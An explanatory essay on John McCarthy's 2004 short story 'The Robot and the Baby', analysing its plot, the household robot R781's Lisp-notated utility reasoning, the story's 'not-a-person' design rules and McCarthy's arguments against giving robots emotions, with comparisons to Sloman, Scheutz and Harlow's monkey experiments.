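# John McCarthy's "The Robot and the Baby": designing robots not to be loved

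## The author, the story and its plot

*The Robot and the Baby* (2004) is a science-fiction short story by the American computer scientist John McCarthy. Its central character is a household robot, deliberately designed to be ugly and cold so that people, especially children, would not mistake it for a person. The plot follows what the robot does when a neglected baby in its household will die unless he believes that somebody loves him.

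McCarthy (1927–2011) was one of the founders of artificial intelligence research and gave the field its name. In 1955 he took the lead in writing a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on "artificial intelligence". He later told his colleague Nils Nilsson that he had to call it something. Nilsson's memoir, *John McCarthy 1927–2011* (2012), is the source for much of what follows. In 1958 McCarthy began work on Lisp, which soon became the standard programming language of AI research in the United States. Most of his own research was on common sense. People know without effort that a car will get them to the airport and that they must first walk to the car. McCarthy wanted to write such knowledge down as sentences in a logical language and have a program draw conclusions from them. *Programs with Common Sense*, his 1958 conference paper, proposed a system of this kind, called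 the Advice Taker. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the idea half-baked. McCarthy spent the rest of his career developing it, mostly at Stanford University. On *John McCarthy's Home Page*, he describes the 1958 paper as probably the first on "logical AI", meaning AI that uses logic to represent what the machine knows.

McCarthy retired on 1 January 2001, according to Stanford Engineering's obituary, *Stanford’s John McCarthy, seminal figure of artificial intelligence is dead at 84*. He started the file that holds the story on the night of 16 February that year. A line at the foot of the text gives the starting time to the second and shows that he typeset the present version on 16 October 2004. He posted the story free on his Stanford website. The bibliographic site Author Wars, in its entry for *The Robot and the Baby*, dates the first posting to 2001, so some version was probably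 online well before the typeset one. An anthology reprinted the story after his death.

Donahue (2021), in *Android Linguistics*, a doctoral dissertation on AI and language, points out that McCarthy posted other stories on the site and mentioned many more that he did not think worth publishing. Donahue also quotes McCarthy as saying that he wrote "The Robot and the Baby" "just as a story", but that it "partly illustrates my opinions about what household robots should be like". McCarthy did not say which part. Donahue's footnote credits the comment to the story, but the 2004 text does not contain it, and it may come from a note that introduced the story online.

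### The plot

Eliza Rambo, a single mother addicted to alcohol and crack, lives in a small apartment with her 23-month-old son, Travis, and a household robot, R781, shaped like a giant metal spider. R781 tells her that the baby will not eat and will die without human love. She answers, "Love the fucking baby, yourself." R781 cannot love, since nobody programmed it to, but it calculates that it should pretend. It wraps itself in a blanket, stuffs two jacket sleeves with toilet paper to make arms, gives itself a face like a Barbie doll's and adopts a woman's voice. Travis drinks his bottle. Eliza kicks R781 and throws it out along with the baby.

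On the street, passers-by assume a kidnapping and call the police. One officer offers to shoot the robot, but her captain prefers to talk to it. R781 refuses to hand Travis over because its mistress has authorised nobody else to touch him. Robot Central, the company that programs the robots, downloads R781's memory and finds no malfunction. By now seven billion people are watching. The captain asks R781 for advice, takes it, and sends the robot and the baby off with a policewoman. Robot Central convenes a committee, which votes 10 to 5 that R781 should keep caring for Travis but for no other baby.

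Lawyers persuade Eliza to sue. Robot Central agrees to pay $51 million, decides to fight after its chief executive learns that the public would probably back him, and finally settles for less. On television, R781 faces the actress who plays Eliza in a film about the case and tells her that it has no wants of its own and does not want any. Eliza goes through rehabilitation, marries her lawyer, takes Travis back and has three more children. R781 goes to the Smithsonian Institution, where it puts on its old costume for visitors and poses for photographs with their babies.

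The affair also increases demand for child-care robots, which had been illegal but are legalized five years later. Many children then grow up more attached to their robot nannies than to their parents, much as opponents had feared. The remedy is to make the nannies somewhat severe and to program each one to be only as nice as the parents' own niceness warrants, so that parents can still win their children's affection. The story ends with the sentence "This often worked."

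### How to read the robot's reasoning

At the point where R781 decides to pretend, McCarthy stops narrating and prints about twenty lines from the robot's "internal diary file". They are in the notation of Lisp. The name is short for "list processor", and the notation consists of lists inside brackets. The first item in each list says how to treat the items after it, so that 2 + 3 becomes `(+ 2 3)`. One of the shortest lines in the diary is this:

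`(= (Command 337) (Love Travis))`

The outer list begins with an equals sign, which means that the two items after it are the same. The first, `(Command 337)`, is the order that R781 has filed under the number 337. The second, `(Love Travis)`, is an action followed by the person who is to receive it. Donahue suggests reading the equals sign as "is" and the bracketed words as a sentence with its verb at the front, as in Irish or Biblical Hebrew, which gives "Command 337 is: love Travis." The list leaves out Eliza's swearing and sarcasm and keeps an instruction that a program can compare with other facts in its memory.

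Longer lines work the same way, with lists nested inside lists:

`(Will-cause (Not (Believes Travis) (Loved Travis)) (Die Travis))`

The line begins with `Will-cause`, so it names a cause and then an effect, which is Travis's death. Donahue paraphrases the cause as Travis's belief that he is not loved. But `Not` comes before `Believes`, which favours a slightly different reading, in which Travis dies because he lacks the belief that somebody loves him. This reading also suits the plot better, because a baby with almost no vocabulary is unlikely to have formed the opinion that he is unloved, but he can easily lack the belief that he is loved.

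The lines are there for people to read, not for a computer to run. The first closes one more bracket than it opens, and the line about Travis closes a bracket too early, after `(Believes Travis`. They look less like a program, which is a series of steps to carry out, than like the sentences McCarthy had wanted the Advice Taker to reason with. R781 is in effect the Advice Taker with limbs. Donahue compares the two and finds that the story works out the robot's dealings with the baby in roughly as much detail as the 1958 paper works out the trip to the airport.

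Several of the lines contain numbers. For example, `(= (Value (Die Travis)) -0.883)` gives Travis's death a value of -0.883. A value represents how much an outcome or an action counts. It is positive if the program should seek it, negative if the program should avoid it, and further from zero the more it matters. Economists call this a utility. The numbers have no unit and mean nothing on their own. When two considerations conflict, the program can compare their values and take the course with the higher one.

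Nothing in the story supports reading such a number as a feeling, as if R781 dreaded the baby's death to the extent of 0.883. The values come from outside the robot, and some come from politics. Privacy campaigners, for example, have successfully lobbied for a large negative value on telling the authorities anything that a robot's owner says or does. The program also gives a positive value to obeying an order. When R781 explains itself on television, it says that robots want only what serves the goals people give them.

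The whole plot depends on the fact that the rule against imitating a person is written as a number, so other considerations can outweigh it. An absolute ban would have held whatever happened to Travis. On the day of the story, another consideration outweighs the rule by a very small margin.

### The satire

McCarthy's friends knew him as a joker. Nilsson remembers his "puckish humor" and his view that at least 98 percent of any bureaucracy could be eliminated, along with 98 percent of its follies. On his home page in the late 1990s, McCarthy warned visitors that some of his essays "are supposed to be funny". Much of the story is humorous too, and some of its proposals look very odd if read as a plan for the year 2055 and after.

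McCarthy portrays officials unfavorably. While the police are trying to find help for a sick baby, a man from the Personal Privacy Administration arrives by remote-controlled robot and forbids them to use what R781 has recorded. He says they may file a request, and that what happens to the baby in the meantime is not his concern. The Washington Post then hires hackers, who find the mother at once, and the paper publishes her whereabouts with an editorial on the public's right to know.

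Seventeen lawyers turn up at Eliza's building in person and 103 more by robot, and the police draw lots to decide which two may ring the bell. The first tells her that the robot has kidnapped her baby. This fails because she told the robot to take him. The second mentions millions of dollars, and she asks him in. She claims $20 million for pain and suffering and $20 billion in punitive damages. McCarthy, a mathematician by training, makes the fees add up. Subtracting $11 million in legal expenses from the $51 million settlement leaves $40 million, and the lawyer's 30 percent share of that is the $12 million he receives in the story.

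Pressure groups on both sides raise money from the case. The Anti-Robot League raises $743 million after the film comes out. After the television debate it raises another $281 million, but the Give-Robots-Personalities League raises $453 million, apparently because many people find a robot without desires boring. The crowd of spectators grows tenfold every five minutes because there is no war or interesting crime to watch. Fifty-three million of them offer advice or make demands, including 3 million who want the robot shot at once and 11 million who want it to have a medal. Others rent robots in the city so they can demonstrate there from home, and when the supply runs out at 5,000, they complain that somebody is violating their right to free speech. McCarthy began the story in 2001, before the large social networks existed, and its portrayal of the crowd has dated less than most of its jokes.

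Some of the background technology in the story consists of ideas that McCarthy took seriously, and the story presents them without jokes. When R781 steps outside, the street has no cars, because construction robots have moved traffic and parking to a level below, and some of the demonstrators arrive on "sky wires". A footnote sends the reader to a page on McCarthy's website about skywires, a system for carrying people around a city in cars that hang from cables. Donahue traces the underground traffic to McCarthy's speculations about future technology as well.

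It is harder to tell how much of the robot McCarthy approved of. In most scenes R781 plays the straight man, answering politely and exactly while the people around it shout, but some of its behaviour is a joke at the expense of the politicians who regulated it. R781 will not play back Eliza's bad language to the police until the women among them assure it that they are not ladies. The narrator explains that this rule was a compromise in Congress to satisfy a senator who would have preferred no household robots at all. R781 is also under orders to keep silent towards the authorities, partly because of the privacy lobby, and this helps to leave Travis without any other rescuer. Since legislation as well as engineering shaped R781, only some of it can be McCarthy's own idea of a good household robot. The refusal to give it feelings, or the appearance of them, is certainly his, because he had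 argued for it under his own name six years before he wrote the story.

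## The rules for household robots and McCarthy's reasons for them

In the story, household robots first become available in 2055, and from that year the law requires their makers to follow the not-a-person principle, which means designing robots so that people, above all children, do not regard them as persons. McCarthy's lawmakers fear that children who took a household robot for a person might have psychological difficulties while young and cause political difficulties as adults, for example by starting a movement for robots' rights. According to the narrator, robots have no desires that such a movement could defend, but people might campaign for them anyway. Some "romantics" have already demanded robots with desires of their own, which the law forbids. A senator, whom the narrator calls sensible, observes that people pretend their cars have personalities but nobody imagines a car voting,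 and the law aims to have people see robots the same way.

### A robot that is hard to like

Several of the rules make the robot unattractive. R781 has a spider's body with eight limbs, four with joints and four like tentacles. Its appearance frightens most people at first, and a few never tolerate such a robot in the house. Its voice is metallic, slightly repellent and neither male nor female, and it speaks only as much as its work requires. To a small child, the robot therefore doesn't look human or sound like a parent.

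Other rules limit contact between robots and children. A robot may not speak to a child under eight or react to what the child says, so a child who tries to make friends with it gets no response. Congress also postponed child-care robots for 25 years, after which it might allow experiments in limited areas. When signing the bill, the President was sure that parents would not want their children to depend emotionally on robots, no matter how much labor that saved. During the postponement, a household robot may care for a baby only in an emergency. R781's program covers only what it needs to avoid injuring babies and to carry them out of burning buildings. It learned the rest of what it knows about babies by reading the Internet. Eliza gets around the restriction by declaring another emergency whenever R781 questions an order to clean Travis up.

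The robots are fragile on the outside, so parts fall off if somebody kicks one. The narrator explains only that this sometimes relieves people's feelings. It may also help keep people from loving the robots, because a robot that drops a part looks like a damaged appliance and invites less pity than one that cries out.

The narrator reports that the rules seem to work and that hardly anyone becomes attached to a robot. They work less well on Travis, who winces whenever R781 speaks to him. R781 tells the police that it needed its costume to overcome the repulsion that robots are meant to cause in babies and children. This seems to conflict with the narrator's earlier remark that babies scarcely notice robots, and McCarthy does not reconcile the two. Either way, the design makes things harder for a child who has nobody else.

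Unlike these rules, the ban on desires concerns what happens inside the robot. McCarthy explains it through the television debate. R781 denies having wanted the baby or money, and says that a robot has wants only as means to the goals people give it. It could want a bottle for Travis, but only because it was trying to keep him alive. The actress asks whether it would like to have wants of its own, and R781 answers that having no wants includes having no wants about wants. She then asks what it would want if somebody programmed it to want things. It replies that it would want whatever Robot Central chose, such as any of the wants that robots have had in science fiction. When she repeats the question, R781 rewords its answer, because its programmers knew that people often miss an answer the first time and get angry if they hear it again verbatim. The actress is looking for a hidden self with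 suppressed wishes, but on R781's account its wants depend only on its program and would change if the program did.

### The argument of 1995

The narrator says that somebody first proposed the not-a-person principle in 1995, but does not say who. At a workshop in Oxford that August, McCarthy gave a paper with a section headed "Robots Should Not be Equipped with Human-like Emotions". The close match in date and content suggests that the narrator is referring to this paper, but no text by McCarthy connects the two.

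*Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) is mostly about the self-knowledge that a robot needs. In the section on emotions, McCarthy begins with people and tries to assume as little as possible about them. People reason mainly with the ideas they are conscious of at the moment, while their other ideas stay in the background until some process brings them forward. Which ideas come forward matters a great deal because everyday reasoning is "nonmonotonic", meaning that an extra fact can overturn a conclusion. For example, the passers-by who see R781 carrying Travis conclude that it has kidnapped him, but they would not if they also knew that his mother had thrown him and the robot out.

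McCarthy argues that emotions change which ideas come to mind. Anger, for example, brings to mind its target and ways of attacking that target. In his account, substances like hormones open gates that admit whole classes of beliefs at once. He gives the example of a man with paranoia who believes that the CIA is following him and influencing him with radio waves. The man loses the belief when he takes his medicine and regains it when he stops. McCarthy reasons that blood chemistry cannot contain a theory about the CIA, so the chemicals must let in ideas of threat stored in the brain. He suggests that schizophrenia and depression are also faults in the gates. He offers no clinical evidence for this, but his conclusion about robots requires only that emotions affect what people think about.

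Such a mechanism suits simple animals, and humans inherited it from their animal ancestors. A robot has no such ancestors, so somebody would have to build the mechanism on purpose. McCarthy describes how a program could keep a number for its level of fear, and how that number could influence which sentences enter its short-term memory. He therefore accepts that a robot with human-like emotions is possible, but he objects to making one.

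One objection is that the mechanism would let in ideas in an uncontrolled way. People call a direct reaction to danger "panic" and advise one another to react rationally instead. If a robot ought to act against harmful people, McCarthy wants its designers to write that into its goals and rank it against the others. R781 weighs the baby's death in this way, by giving it a value, and engineers can read the comparison afterwards. A level of fear would act earlier, by determining which considerations R781 compared at all, so a sufficiently frightened R781 might never have thought of the blanket and the doll's face.

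McCarthy also objects that human subgoals can become independent of the goals they first served. A child, for example, learns ideas of good and bad to please its parents, but can later hold them apart from any wish to please. McCarthy says a robot's subgoal should never come to dominate the larger goal that gave rise to it, and the wants R781 describes on television follow this rule exactly. The child is an odd example of a human flaw, though, since most people would prefer a neighbor who stays honest after no longer needing parental approval. A robot that follows McCarthy's rule can't develop that kind of independent honesty, so it can be no better than the goals people give it.

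His remaining argument is that designers should not give people good reason to pity or dislike a robot. If a robot shows sadness, boredom or anger, he argues, people will treat it as a person, starting with children, and robots will then probably gain some standing in human society, which he calls "complicated enough already". This covers nearly all of the not-a-person principle, including its special concern about children. It also applies to a robot that looks sad but feels nothing, which explains why the story's law regulates bodies and voices as well as programs.

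McCarthy held this view years before the date given in the story. In a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he distinguished between intellect and motivation. He held that any creature facing the problems humans face, even a Martian, will need a similar intellect. Human motives, however, seem to have "many accidental features" that a Martian might lack and that programmers would have no wish to copy. He did not argue the point there, but he gave an argument four years later in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a draft for a general audience. He wrote that giving machines emotional qualities would be a bad idea because people already have enough trouble working out their duties to other people and to animals. They should not create robots that anyone could feel sorry for, or that could feel sorry for themselves. This argument does not yet involve children.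 It raises a moral worry about beings that might really have claims on us, while the story's law deals with robots that have no such claims and with people who think they do.

### What a robot may have in its head

McCarthy was nevertheless one of the better-known defenders of talking about machines as if they had minds. In 1979 he proposed that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. By this standard, even a thermostat can have beliefs, though not the belief that it is a thermostat. Its three possible beliefs are that the room is too hot, too cold or all right.

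In the 1983 draft, McCarthy imagines a more elaborate climate controller that knows everyone's preferences and settles conflicts by a formula in the small print. A child could not read the manual, but could understand that the machine thinks Grandpa is in the room, and could ask somebody to tell it that he is not. McCarthy considers this good anthropomorphism because other words would convey the same thing less conveniently. Saying "This terminal hates me!" and hitting the terminal is silly, because attributing hatred to it explains nothing.

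Robots may also know a great deal about themselves. In *Todd Moody's Zombies*, a reply to the philosopher Todd Moody, McCarthy (1997) lists what a robot needs for this. It should keep a journal of physical and intellectual events, observe its own goals and intentions, and remember how it reached its beliefs, so that it can answer questions such as "Why do I believe p?" It should also understand what choices it has, an ability McCarthy counts as free will. These requirements, he writes, amount to a substantial part of human consciousness, but they do not include a human emotional structure. R781 meets many of them. It keeps a journal in its diary file, and it can tell a police captain why it is wearing a blanket.

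The line between the two is less sharp than the story suggests. In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, a draft from April 2004, six months before he typeset the story, McCarthy (2004) thought it would be useful to give robots something that people could properly call hopes. He was more careful about fears. In humans a fear is not simply the opposite of a hope, because they involve different hormones. Designers could perhaps make it the opposite in a robot, but he "wouldn't jump to the conclusion" that they should. So he accepted a lasting attitude towards the future if the robot could observe it and reason about it, but he wanted to leave out the chemistry and any program that imitates its effects.

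### Would emotions arrive anyway?

McCarthy was answering *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981), which traces emotions to the interaction of motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfils or violates one motive, the effect can disturb processes that other motives have started. Sloman (1990) summarised the argument in a newsgroup message, *Emotions*. An intelligent agent in an unpredictable world has many changing motives and limited resources. It needs mechanisms to cope with this, and those mechanisms can "incidentally" produce emotional states without anyone having to build them in.

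McCarthy replies that giving a robot human-like emotions would take a special effort, beyond making it intelligent. This is convincing for emotions as he describes them. Sloman accepts that the full human range, including nausea and being startled, would require a body like ours or a simulation of one. But he also thinks that a mind with almost no body could be excited about a possible deep mathematical discovery and sorrowful when it failed. Such states need no hormones, so an argument about chemical gates does not rule them out. Sloman adds that an agent must be able to monitor itself to feel its emotions, and self-monitoring is what McCarthy most wanted robots to have. If Sloman is right that a mind with almost no body could have emotions, a robot built to McCarthy's design would have the self-monitoring needed to feel them.

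The roboticist Scheutz, in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, develops Sloman's point by comparing emotions to "thrashing", in which an overloaded computer spends its time moving data in and out of memory and gets little else done. Engineers don't intend computers to thrash, but their designs make it possible. Scheutz expects some emotions to appear in complex robots in the same way. He also notes that an operating system can detect thrashing and suspend programs until it stops, and that similar safeguards might prevent most negative emotional states. McCarthy could therefore fall back on having engineers treat any unplanned emotions as faults and suppress them.

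Scheutz would rather give robots some emotional mechanisms, and one of his reasons is speed. A robot often cannot compute the best action in the time it has, but a quick evaluation of the situation as good or bad, which can interrupt its other work, may give a good enough answer. He is particularly doubtful about machines that make ethical decisions by calculating every outcome. R781 decides roughly in this way, and McCarthy makes it easy by giving the robot only a handful of considerations and enough time to compare them. A fire in the apartment would have been a harder test. Scheutz thinks experiments should determine how useful emotional mechanisms are, and he predicts that they will help with some tasks and not with others. McCarthy might also accept an interrupt that engineers can inspect and rank among the robot's goals.

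They disagree more sharply over R781's coldness. Scheutz argues that people interpret a robot's lack of emotion as indifference. For example, an elderly woman in pain may conclude that the robot helping her out of bed does not care. He thinks it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to build robots that do not trigger human social instincts, and he fears one-sided bonds in which people love machines that feel nothing. He proposes giving robots genuine emotions so that the bond can be mutual. He admits that the robots may then suffer, but considers this the lesser evil.

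Scheutz's remedy would bring about what McCarthy wanted to prevent in 1983. People would have new duties to machines that could feel sorry for themselves, and a robots' rights movement would have a real grievance. It is also unclear how the remedy would help the children in the story, since a child who prefers the robot to its parents would be just as attached if the robot returned the affection. Scheutz's criticism of the cold robot, which Travis illustrates well, is stronger than his remedy.

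### Asking for consequences

McCarthy has a separate rule for AI systems that give advice. The chief executive of Robot Central follows what the narrator calls the 1990s principle: "Never ask an AI system what to do." The user should instead ask what would follow from each possible action, and then choose. As with the not-a-person principle, the narrator does not say who first proposed this one.

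In McCarthy's story, the $51 million settlement is almost complete when the executive asks his system to explore his possible actions and their consequences. It returns 43 options. One is to appeal to the four billion people who wanted R781 to keep caring for Travis. The executive would tell them that giving in to the lawsuit would force him to reprogram every robot never to simulate a human, whatever happened to babies, and ask them whether he should fight. The system's forecast is that 82% would say yes, though news in the days before the poll could change this. The executive, who is sentimental about robots, likes this option and decides to fight.

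Like the ban on desires, the rule has machines supply the facts and people supply the wishes. It does not guarantee that the wishes are wise. The system can also still steer a decision, without recommending anything, by selecting and wording the options. It has picked 43 courses of action out of an enormous number, and the winning one comes with a speech already drafted.

Captain Farrel is less careful when he asks R781 for advice on the street. R781 tells him to find a place where it can care for the baby. It doesn't offer alternatives or predict what would happen, and Farrel follows its advice.

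## The robot's decision and the inquiry into it

R781 has better evidence that Travis is dying than his refusal to eat. Its infrared sensors show that his hands and feet are very cold despite the warm room and his blankets. Its air analyzer indicates that his blood is becoming dangerously acidic. According to a pediatrics book on the Internet, he will die without human love. A neighbor who knew all this would telephone somebody, but R781 does not, for reasons recorded in its diary.

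### The cost of calling for help

Eliza has a standing order against contacting child welfare. Privacy campaigners also won a penalty of -1.02 for telling the authorities about an owner, while Travis's death has a value of -0.883. Even without Eliza's order, reporting her would avoid a loss of 0.883 but incur a penalty of 1.02, for a net value of -0.137. McCarthy mentions the penalty in one sentence between two lines of the diary, without comment, but it is probably the most damning number in the story. The campaigners presumably wanted to stop robots from reporting their owners' drinking, but the penalty is the same whatever the report is about, so it also stops a robot from reporting that a baby is dying.

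R781 does not follow this rule consistently. When a police officer asks who forbade it to speak to Child Welfare, it answers that its mistress did, and it later recites her order. Both answers tell the authorities something she said, though it still refuses to tell them where she is.

### An order that R781 cannot carry out

Eliza, having declined to love the baby herself, also ordered R781 to do it. R781 files this order as command 337 and marks it as impossible to execute, because a robot cannot perform the action "love". But Travis needs only to believe that somebody loves him, and according to the diary, he will live if he believes that R781 does.

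The obstacle is a general rule in the diary:

`(Implies (Believes y (Loves x y)) (Believes y (Person x)))`

For any x and y, if y believes that x loves y, then y believes that x is a person. The next line gives a value of -0.900 to a person believing that a robot is a person. R781 concludes that it must not cause Travis to believe that R781 is a person, which seems to rule out the only thing that would save him.

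The conflict depends entirely on that rule, and the rule is doubtful. Many children believe the family dog loves them without thinking it is a person. Without the rule, R781 could have comforted Travis without any penalty. The figures are also strange, because they rate a child's mistaken belief about a robot as slightly worse than the child's death. The story does not say who set either number, and perhaps nobody had ever compared them.

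Another rule makes R781 verify a requirement whenever an action has a value below -0.5. (The text has an inverted exclamation mark in place of the less-than sign, a common error with the typesetting program McCarthy used.) R781 therefore checks for any additional consideration and finds that command 337 can be interpreted non-literally, as a command to simulate loving Travis. Obeying people has a positive value in its program, so this interpretation counts in favor of the pretense. In the final line, simulating love has a value of 0.902.

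| What R781 weighs | Value |
|---|---|
| Telling the authorities what its owner said or did | -1.02 |
| A person's believing that a robot is a person | -0.900 |
| Travis's death | -0.883 |
| Simulating love for Travis | 0.902 |

The narrator compares 0.902 with the penalty of 0.900, and R781 acts on the difference of 0.002.

Preventing Travis's death would not have been enough to justify simulating love, because it is worth 0.883, which is 0.017 less than the penalty. Eliza's order, given in an angry refusal to look after her son, therefore saves him. If she had said nothing, or had told R781 to leave him alone, R781 would have remained a metal spider and Travis would have died. Robot Central later confirms to the committee that only her words raised the value of simulating love enough to make R781 act.

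The printed figures do not show that the order contributed 0.019, the difference between 0.902 and 0.883. One line gives obeying an order a value of 0.6 and another gives obeying a command 0.4, without explaining the distinction. A further line seems to halve the value when the interpretation is non-literal. That would make the order worth 0.3 or 0.2, and adding either to 0.883 would give a total well above 1, so the decision would not have been close. Another line gives obeying directives a value of -0.833, but the minus sign looks like a mistake, since it would make obedience something to avoid. The narrator introduces the lines as only some of R781's thoughts, so readers cannot reconstruct 0.902 from them.

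With such a narrow margin, the decision also depends on R781's certainty. The diary records that Travis's belief *will* cause him to live, and it contains no probabilities. If R781 had allowed a 1 percent chance that Travis would die even if the disguise convinced him, and had multiplied values by probabilities, the benefit would have fallen by about 0.009. That is more than four times the margin, so R781 would have done nothing.

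### The disguise and Harlow's monkeys

After deciding to simulate love, R781 searches the Internet for a method and finds an account of infant rhesus monkeys that died in a bare cage but survived if they had a soft surface with a texture like their mother's. It covers its body and six of its eight limbs with the blanket and puts the stuffed sleeves on the other two. It adapts a voice program to "motherese", the exaggerated speech that adults use with babies, and repeats words from a list of children's vocabulary. Speaking to the baby also breaks the rule against speaking to children under eight, a rule that has no assigned value in the diary.

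McCarthy does not name the experimenter, but the account closely resembles the work of Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin. In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) reported that a baby monkey on a bare wire-mesh floor "survives with difficulty, if at all" during its first five days. Babies did better with a wire-mesh cone in the cage, and became healthy if terry cloth covered it. The story's version is exaggerated, since Harlow did not say that every infant died on bare wire, and even the uncovered cone helped.

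This was a preliminary observation, and the experiments that made Harlow famous were about affection instead of survival. He gave eight newborn monkeys two artificial mothers each, one of bare wire and one covered in terry cloth. Four infants got milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth one. Harlow reported a year later in *Love in Infant Monkeys* that the two groups drank the same amount and gained weight at the same rate. Both groups spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother. When a mechanical teddy bear came towards them beating a drum, they ran to the cloth mother for comfort, even if the wire mother fed them. Harlow concluded that soft bodily contact mattered much more than food in making infants love their mothers. Many psychologists had thought that this love came from associating the mother with food.

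He also kept four infants for about eight months without a mother of any kind and without touching another monkey. They lived, but they later spent only about half as much time with a cloth mother as the other infants did. After being separated from her, they soon lost interest in her. This is evidence that early deprivation does lasting damage to an infant's capacity for attachment. It does not support the pediatrics book's prediction that an unloved baby will die, although Travis's more immediate problem is that he has stopped eating.

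The experiments support the blanket more strongly than any other part of R781's costume. They also give some support to rocking, because all the infants preferred a rocking cloth mother to a stationary one, although Harlow found that motion mattered far less than contact. The case for the Barbie face is weak. The first infant in the project had a cloth mother whose head was a plain ball of wood, because nobody had had time to design a face. After 180 days, the experimenters gave it two mothers with painted faces. According to Harlow, the infant kept turning the faces to the back to see only smooth wood, and eventually it pulled the heads off and rolled them into its cage. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one monkey that was used to a blank head. Still, it suggests that R781 could have tried the blanket and rocking first. That might have been enough to make Travis drink, and it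 would have done less to make him think that R781 was a person.

Harlow joked that his cloth "mother-machine", which never scolded or bit, was superior to the real thing. But Sidowski and Lindsley report in *Harry Frederick Harlow*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, that real mothers were significantly better than artificial ones at socializing their young, and that play with other young monkeys also mattered a great deal. Some females that had grown up in isolation severely abused their own newborns. According to *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, Zhang's 2017 review of more than sixty years of such research, artificial mothers helped isolated monkeys control some of their disturbed behavior and begin crude social contact. In one study, however, monkeys with an artificial mother and limited time with companions bit themselves more than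 monkeys reared by real mothers or with companions alone.

A soft robot might get a baby through a crisis, but it would be a poor way to bring one up. A caller to the television debate makes much the same objection, asking why R781 did not think about Travis's long-term welfare and find him a family that would see to his education. R781 replies that its program interprets a metaphorical order "in the narrowest reasonable context". Love normally includes concern for how a child's life will go, but R781 took the word to mean only what would keep Travis alive.

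### One baby against a precedent

Robot Central's committee meets mostly by remote connection. Hundreds of millions of people attend, and Captain Farrel takes part from a sofa in the street. The committee soon establishes that nobody had reprogrammed R781 and that nothing in it had broken. This makes the committee's job harder, because there is no fault to repair and it must decide whether it likes what the program does.

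Raising coefficient c221, the penalty for simulating a human, by 0.05 would be an easy way to prevent a repetition. If c221 is the 0.900 in the diary, as seems likely, it would rise to 0.950, and the value of simulating love would fall short by 0.048. But the next robot in R781's position would then let the baby die, and the committee would have chosen that outcome in advance. Its members split over whether to recommend the change.

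Some of them, along with a few hundred million spectators, hold that saving a life comes first. The professor of pediatrics tells them that R781's diagnosis was essentially correct, that Travis would have died without it, and that the hours of being carried and gently rocked helped to save him. The professor adds that Travis needs much more of this care than even the best child welfare center would provide. His chances would improve if he stayed with the robot for at least ten more days, the professor says, without claiming to know what precedent that would set.

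The Anti-Robot League argues that if robots simulate people in any way, the long-term harm to humanity will outweigh the benefit of saving one "insignificant human", and it asks what kind of movement Travis will join when he grows up. Ninety-three million people take this position. Congress accepted the same argument when it passed the law, though the League's contempt for the baby makes the League easy to dislike. A rule that protects children in general will sometimes harm a particular child, and if people waive it whenever they can see that child, it will soon stop protecting the others.

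Robot Central replies that such cases will be very rare because they require that particular order. This is reassuring only if people don't know the order, and within an hour of the vote they can buy T-shirts printed with a version of Eliza's words.

Robot Central also warns those who want R781 to carry on that it will "drop the baby like a hot potato" as soon as it calculates that Travis would survive without it, even barely. Preventing his death will then no longer count in favor of the pretense, and the penalty for imitating a person will dominate. If the committee wants R781 to continue beyond that point, someone will have to explicitly order it to. This dismays the members, who had each hoped to avoid proposing anything that people could criticize.

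They vote 10 to 5, and the spectators 4 billion to 1 billion, to tell R781 to keep caring for Travis but not to take on any other babies. The story does not say what the minorities wanted or report any change to c221. In his later appeal to the public, the chief executive treats a complete ban on simulating humans as a step he has not yet had to take. The majority leaves the general rule alone and makes an exception for one child by name. That is a sensible compromise for Travis, but it gives no guidance for the next baby, whose robot will have the same program.

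### Whether R781 loved Travis

During the meeting, a professor of humanities suggests that the robot really did love the baby. The computer scientists correct him, saying that they could program a robot to love babies but have not done so, and that simulating love is different. They point out that R781 has no specific attachment to Travis and would act the same way toward any other baby who led it to the same calculations. If they programmed a robot to love, they would make it develop specific attachments.

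The test is to imagine replacing Travis with another baby who is just as cold, hungry and neglected. The reasoning in R781's diary would apply equally to either baby, since its rules have variables in place of names and none of the values depends on anything R781 and Travis have been through together. A loving parent would not accept the exchange. The professor remains unconvinced, and he has a point. Adoptive parents might well have come to love a different child if an agency had sent them one. Their love is specific because they would refuse to swap later on. The computer scientists should therefore apply their test after R781 has spent some weeks with Travis, as well as on the first day. By their account, R781 would still fail, because nothing in its program makes time together count.

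After the committee's order, R781 cares for Travis and for no other baby, so to anyone watching, it behaves as if it had a specific attachment. But its preference comes from an instruction, and Robot Central could transfer that preference to another child by changing the name. An observer would have to read the program or give R781 a new order to find this out.

A professor of philosophy from Berkeley, joined by 9,000 other philosophers, objects that nobody could program a robot to love a baby. McCarthy may have been thinking of John Searle or Hubert Dreyfus, two well-known critics of artificial intelligence who taught there. Another philosopher from the University of California, with 23,000 supporters, goes further and says that the idea of a robot loving is incoherent, which would make "R781 loves Travis" meaningless rather than false. A maverick computer scientist calls the idea obscene,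 whatever programmers may be able to do. The chairman rules all three out of order and accepts the general view among computer scientists that R781 did not love Travis.

He can do this because none of the three thinks that R781 did love Travis. Their disagreement matters more for the proposal of the Give-Robots-Personalities League. Seventy-five million people want Robot Central to reprogram R781 so that it actually loves Travis, and the League's spokesman calls this "the least humanity can do for R781". The change is impossible if the philosophers are right, and possible but illegal if the computer scientists are right, because it would give R781 a desire of its own. The spokesman's wording is also odd, since he offers love as a reward to a robot that wants nothing, when Travis is the one who could benefit. The not-a-person principle was supposed to prevent this kind of sympathy, which here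 comes from people who have only watched R781 on a screen.

Nobody on the committee asks whether Travis has come to love R781, even though the law was mainly about children's feelings toward robots. Harlow's infant monkeys became strongly attached to a cloth-covered frame that felt nothing for them. McCarthy writes that Eliza and her husband took Travis back, but not how he reacted to losing the robot.

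### The child-care robots

The President who signed the original bill misjudged what parents would want. Once child-care robots become legal, the narrator says the consequences are "pretty much what the opponents had feared", and many children prefer their robot nannies to their parents.

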